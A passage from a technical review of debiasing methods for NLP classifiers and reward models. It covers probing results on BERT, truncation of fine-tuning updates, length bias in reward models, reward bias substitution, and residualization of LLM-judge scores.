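A value of 1 means that the probe found nothing useful, and higher values mean that it could extract the feature more easily. The table shows their results for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs, along with accuracy (per cent) on the matching non-entailed pairs in HANS.

| Model | Compression, shared words | HANS, same words | Compression, copied stretch | HANS, contiguous stretch |
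|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| PoE, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| DFL, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularization, weak BERT | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| DFL with TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary training made word overlap easier to extract than in the pretrained model, and every debiasing method made it easier still. Each answer about shared words took about 0.31 bits with ordinary BERT and 0.20 with the last model in the table. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised DFL's exponent from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, compression also rose.

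For negative words in SNLI, compression rose from 3.5 with ordinary training to 5.2 when a hypothesis-only model was used with either PoE or DFL. On FEVER the increases were small, from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. In two of the seven debiased SNLI models, however, the shared-words feature was slightly less accessible than in ordinary BERT, and these models still improved on HANS.

Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the probe tends to extract the bias more easily from models with larger challenge-set gains. The correlation was positive (0.29 to 0.76) in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, and negative (−0.26) for negative words in MNLI. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with ordinary BERT, because each correlation covers only six to eight models and none would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. For HANS, they measured robustness only on non-entailed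 pairs, so a model that had merely changed its default answer would count as robust.

Mendelson and Belinkov's results contradict the claim that these methods produce unbiased representations, but not the claim that they make predictions more robust. A model can hold information without using it to choose a label. The probes also test whether a feature is present, whereas the bias is the feature's link to a label. A model still needs to represent "not", and it may have to detect that two sentences share all their words before it can label them more cautiously. This could explain why debiasing makes the overlap easier to extract, though the experiments don't test it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that this increase in extractability is not necessarily bad.

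On nine other probes, for properties such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural, the debiased models differed only slightly from ordinary BERT, mostly within the variation between runs. The increase in linguistic information was therefore largely specific to the biased features.

To test whether a model still uses the cue, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues correlated its loss on individual examples with the loss of a bias-only model. If the main model depends on the cue, its loss should be high and low on the same examples as the bias-only model's. PoE and DFL both lowered this correlation compared with ordinary training. PoE lowered it more on MNLI and DFL lowered it more on HANS, and in each case that method also had the better challenge-set score. The correlation would also fall if a model just got worse at biased examples, so a lower correlation shows reduced dependence on the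 cue but not what replaced it.

The stored information could matter if someone reuses the model. A new classifier trained on a debiased encoder with biased data could learn the cue at least as easily as before debiasing, and nothing in the encoder would prevent the classifier from relying on that cue.

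## Do the methods and their cost carry over to large language models and reward models?

Researchers have applied similar corrections to models with billions of parameters, but they have rarely measured the loss of in-domain accuracy in the same way as for BERT. PoE did not lower the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model on held-out preferences. Other corrections improved the scores they targeted but often lowered other scores, in one case by 15 points on factual questions.

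Tests of PoE or reweighting on classifiers with several billion parameters seem to be rare. Mathew's main model, from 2026, had only 14 million parameters. In earlier experiments, weaker main models lost more accuracy than BERT, so a much larger model might lose less, but this is a guess. Size alone does not remove the bias. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), three large language models did much worse on two new test sets that combine several biases than on HANS. Existing debiasing methods generally helped but still did poorly on the harder set, and even a model with about 200 billion parameters fell far short of the hoped-for performance.

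### Truncating the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, remove the bias after training, without a bias-only model. For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. Singular value decomposition splits the difference into simple components, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

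They keep only the largest $k$ components and add the result back to the original weights. They hypothesize that fine-tuning stores task knowledge mainly in the large components and the shortcut mainly in the small ones.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion. The datasets were MNLI, FEVER, QQP and CivilComments, where comments that mention certain identity groups are more often labelled toxic. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between the examples that follow the shortcut and those that don't. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they reported the largest reduction in this gap that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The gap shrank by 23% to 68%, with only 5% to 20% of the components kept. In the abstract, they claim a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

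The 2-point limit is a poor guide to in-domain accuracy, because the validation sets give both groups equal weight. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the examples that follow the shortcut and 65% of the others, and truncation changes these figures to 85% and 75%. Accuracy on a balanced set stays at 80%, but if 90% of in-domain examples follow the shortcut, in-domain accuracy falls from 92% to 84%. Sun and Troitskii also used the gap between the groups to choose how much to keep, which requires group labels. Their claim that the method needs no such labels doesn't cover this choice.

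In a synthetic case, bias and accuracy could not be separated. Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review in the IMDB training data, so the marker alone predicted the label. In the test data, half the reviews of each kind had the marker. The fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 51%, with a gap of 83 points, while the original model scored 88% with almost no gap. As truncation removed more components, it simply undid the fine-tuning, so accuracy rose and the gap shrank together. With 5% of the components left, accuracy was 87% and the gap was 4 points.

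The same thing may explain part of the result on the natural datasets, as Sun and Troitskii acknowledge. It probably isn't the whole explanation on CivilComments, where keeping randomly chosen components gave a worse trade-off than keeping the largest. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which restricts the size of the update from the start, didn't reproduce the benefit either, though the advantage over LoRA was smaller for the larger models.

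### A product of experts for reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. If it scores the two answers $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability it assigns to the first being better is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The equivalent of in-domain accuracy is how often it scores the preferred answer higher on held-out pairs from the same source. People often choose the longer answer, so a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot trained on its scores then becomes wordier.

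Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied PoE to this problem. As in DRiFt, adding two models' scores gives the product of experts:

$$\sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}} + \Delta_{\text{bias}}) = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)(1-b)}, \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}}),\quad b = \sigma(\Delta_{\text{bias}}),$$

where each $\Delta$ is one model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. (The paper's own formula takes logarithms of the scores, which can't be meant literally, since some of them are negative.) The main model has 7 billion parameters and the bias-only model 560 million. To make the bias-only model rely on length, Shen and colleagues add random noise to its word vectors, which obscures the meaning of an answer but not how long it is. They train both models together and use only the main model to train the chatbot.

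On a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the main model's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 67.5%, so PoE did not reduce in-domain accuracy. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. Much of the length preference remained, which may partly explain why accuracy did not fall. If annotators favour longer answers, a reward model that ignored length completely should agree with them less often.

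At every size Shen and colleagues tried, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only model's accuracy was within a point of the main model's. Length may explain nearly everything these reward models can predict, but more likely the noise left much of the meaning intact and the bias-only model learned from that too.

In one setting, a chatbot trained with the debiased reward model gave answers with an average length of 586, compared with 689 for an ordinarily trained chatbot and 513 before reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred its answers to the ordinarily trained chatbot's 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Shen and colleagues had people judge only a limited number of samples, and they didn't test whether the chatbot lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

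### Subtracting the effect of length after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve $\hat r$ to the scores of many answers as a function of length. They then subtract the difference that the curve predicts:

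$$\hat{\Delta} = (r_1 - r_2) - \big(\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the two answers. If answers of 2,000 characters score 0.8 more on average than answers of 1,000, the longer answer must lead by more than 0.8 to win.

This is correct only if length and quality are unrelated on average. If longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, the correction removes real evidence along with the bias, as can happen in NLI.

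Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark made of pairs of answers in which the better one is known. The best version of their method, which first applies a fixed length penalty, raised the score by 3.11 points on average. Four models got worse, by about a point at most. RewardBench isn't drawn from the reward models' training data, so these drops are only roughly equivalent to a loss of in-domain accuracy.

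They also used the corrected scores to train two chatbots, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were about 9.5 and 7 points higher than with the original scores, though the length adjustment favours methods that keep answers short. On eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, preference training lowered the average score, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3. Correcting the rewards reduced these losses, so in this case debiasing helped preserve general ability.

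In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results from the same correction. They used five reward models to pick the best of several answers to each prompt. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four state-of-the-art reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the same four did so more strongly than before. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points with one reward model. On AlpacaEval, the win rate fell with two and rose with two.

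Removing the overall trend evidently doesn't remove the trend among competing answers, which is what matters when choosing between them. A correction can also fail on data it wasn't built on. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction applied to such data raised one reward model's correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441 and did not significantly change another's.

### When one bias replaces another

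Lamparth and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with a length penalty. They subtracted a fixed amount per token (a word or part of a word) from the reward. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
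|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell by 15 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a researcher who checked only that benchmark would have missed the drop. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

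Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to reward confident answers, so training shifts from making answers longer to making them more confident. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy may also fall because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

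They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked. The optimally trained chatbot depends on both the reward $R$ and the chatbot it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how close the trained chatbot stays to the original. The proof constructs four starting chatbots for which the corrected reward model gets identical test scores. After training, one has improved cleanly, one has improved but picked up another bias, one has a new bias without improving, and one has become worse through over-correction. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to examine the answers that the corrected reward produces and measure other biases as well. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to do this.

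### Residualization in audits

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, ask what such a subtraction proves when an auditor uses it to check a score. They predict the score $s(x)$ from surface features $\phi(x)$, such as length and word overlap, and keep the remainder:

$$s_{\text{adj}}(x) = s(x) - \hat g(\phi(x)).$$

Unlike DRiFt, residualization trains no new main model.

Residualization worked best where Weon and Kang controlled the bias themselves. For 353 programming problems, they wrote a correct and a faulty solution, each with and without comments, and ran tests to confirm which solutions worked. A small public reward model scored a plain correct solution above a commented faulty one only 50.7% of the time. Residualization raised this to 58.6%. It made the effect of comments on the score statistically indistinguishable from zero and hardly changed the average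 difference in score between correct and faulty code. The equivalent of a loss in in-domain accuracy was therefore close to zero, partly because the experiment was designed so that correct and faulty solutions had comments equally often. After residualization, the model scored a commented correct solution above a plain faulty one 55.0% of the time, down from 61.5%.

Correcting for length alone made the effect of one kind of comment several times larger. The full correction also did not carry over reliably to other styles of comment. Of the three styles that Weon and Kang held out, it over-corrected one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

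Residualization clearly lowered performance on ordinary data. The score here rates whether a sentence answers a question. Weon and Kang compared results on all the examples with results on a "slice" of only those that a model of the surface features gets wrong, much like the hard subset of SNLI. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a correct sentence above an incorrect one.

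| Dataset | Slice | All examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.706 → 0.882 | 0.932 → 0.836 |
| DuoRC | 0.807 → 0.863 | 0.951 → 0.867 |
| Natural Questions | 0.402 → 0.658 | 0.783 → 0.717 |

The gain on the slice is weak evidence that the original score was biased. In a simulation where the score did not depend on the surface cue, residualization raised the AUC on the slice from 0.903 to 0.987 but lowered it on all examples from 0.973 to 0.748. The cue favors the wrong answer throughout the slice, so any adjustment against it helps there. A gain on SNLI-hard could partly have the same cause, which is another reason to report such gains alongside in-domain accuracy.

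### Current frontier models

No one appears to have published a controlled test of PoE, DFL or confidence regularization on a current frontier model. The closest evidence comes from Weon and Kang, who used recent language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, as judges of answers or code. They corrected the judges' scores without retraining the models.

On WikiQA, a set of questions and candidate answers, surface features explained 3% of the variation in Haiku 4.5's scores, compared with 31% for an older scoring model. Haiku also had a higher AUC (0.925 versus 0.864). For three judges of the programming solutions, the features explained essentially none of the variation. Weon and Kang had set a threshold of 5% for applying the correction, so the correction did not qualify in any of the four cases. Four tests of a few surface features are too few to show that current models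 are generally free of such biases.

They also tested what residualization would do to a judge that didn't need correcting. They selected programming solutions so that correct ones usually had comments and faulty ones usually didn't. Comments then predicted up to 71% of the variation in Opus 5's scores, but only because Opus 5 scored correct code higher. When comments and correctness coincided perfectly, residualization made the judges prefer correct solutions 27 to 33 percentage points less often.
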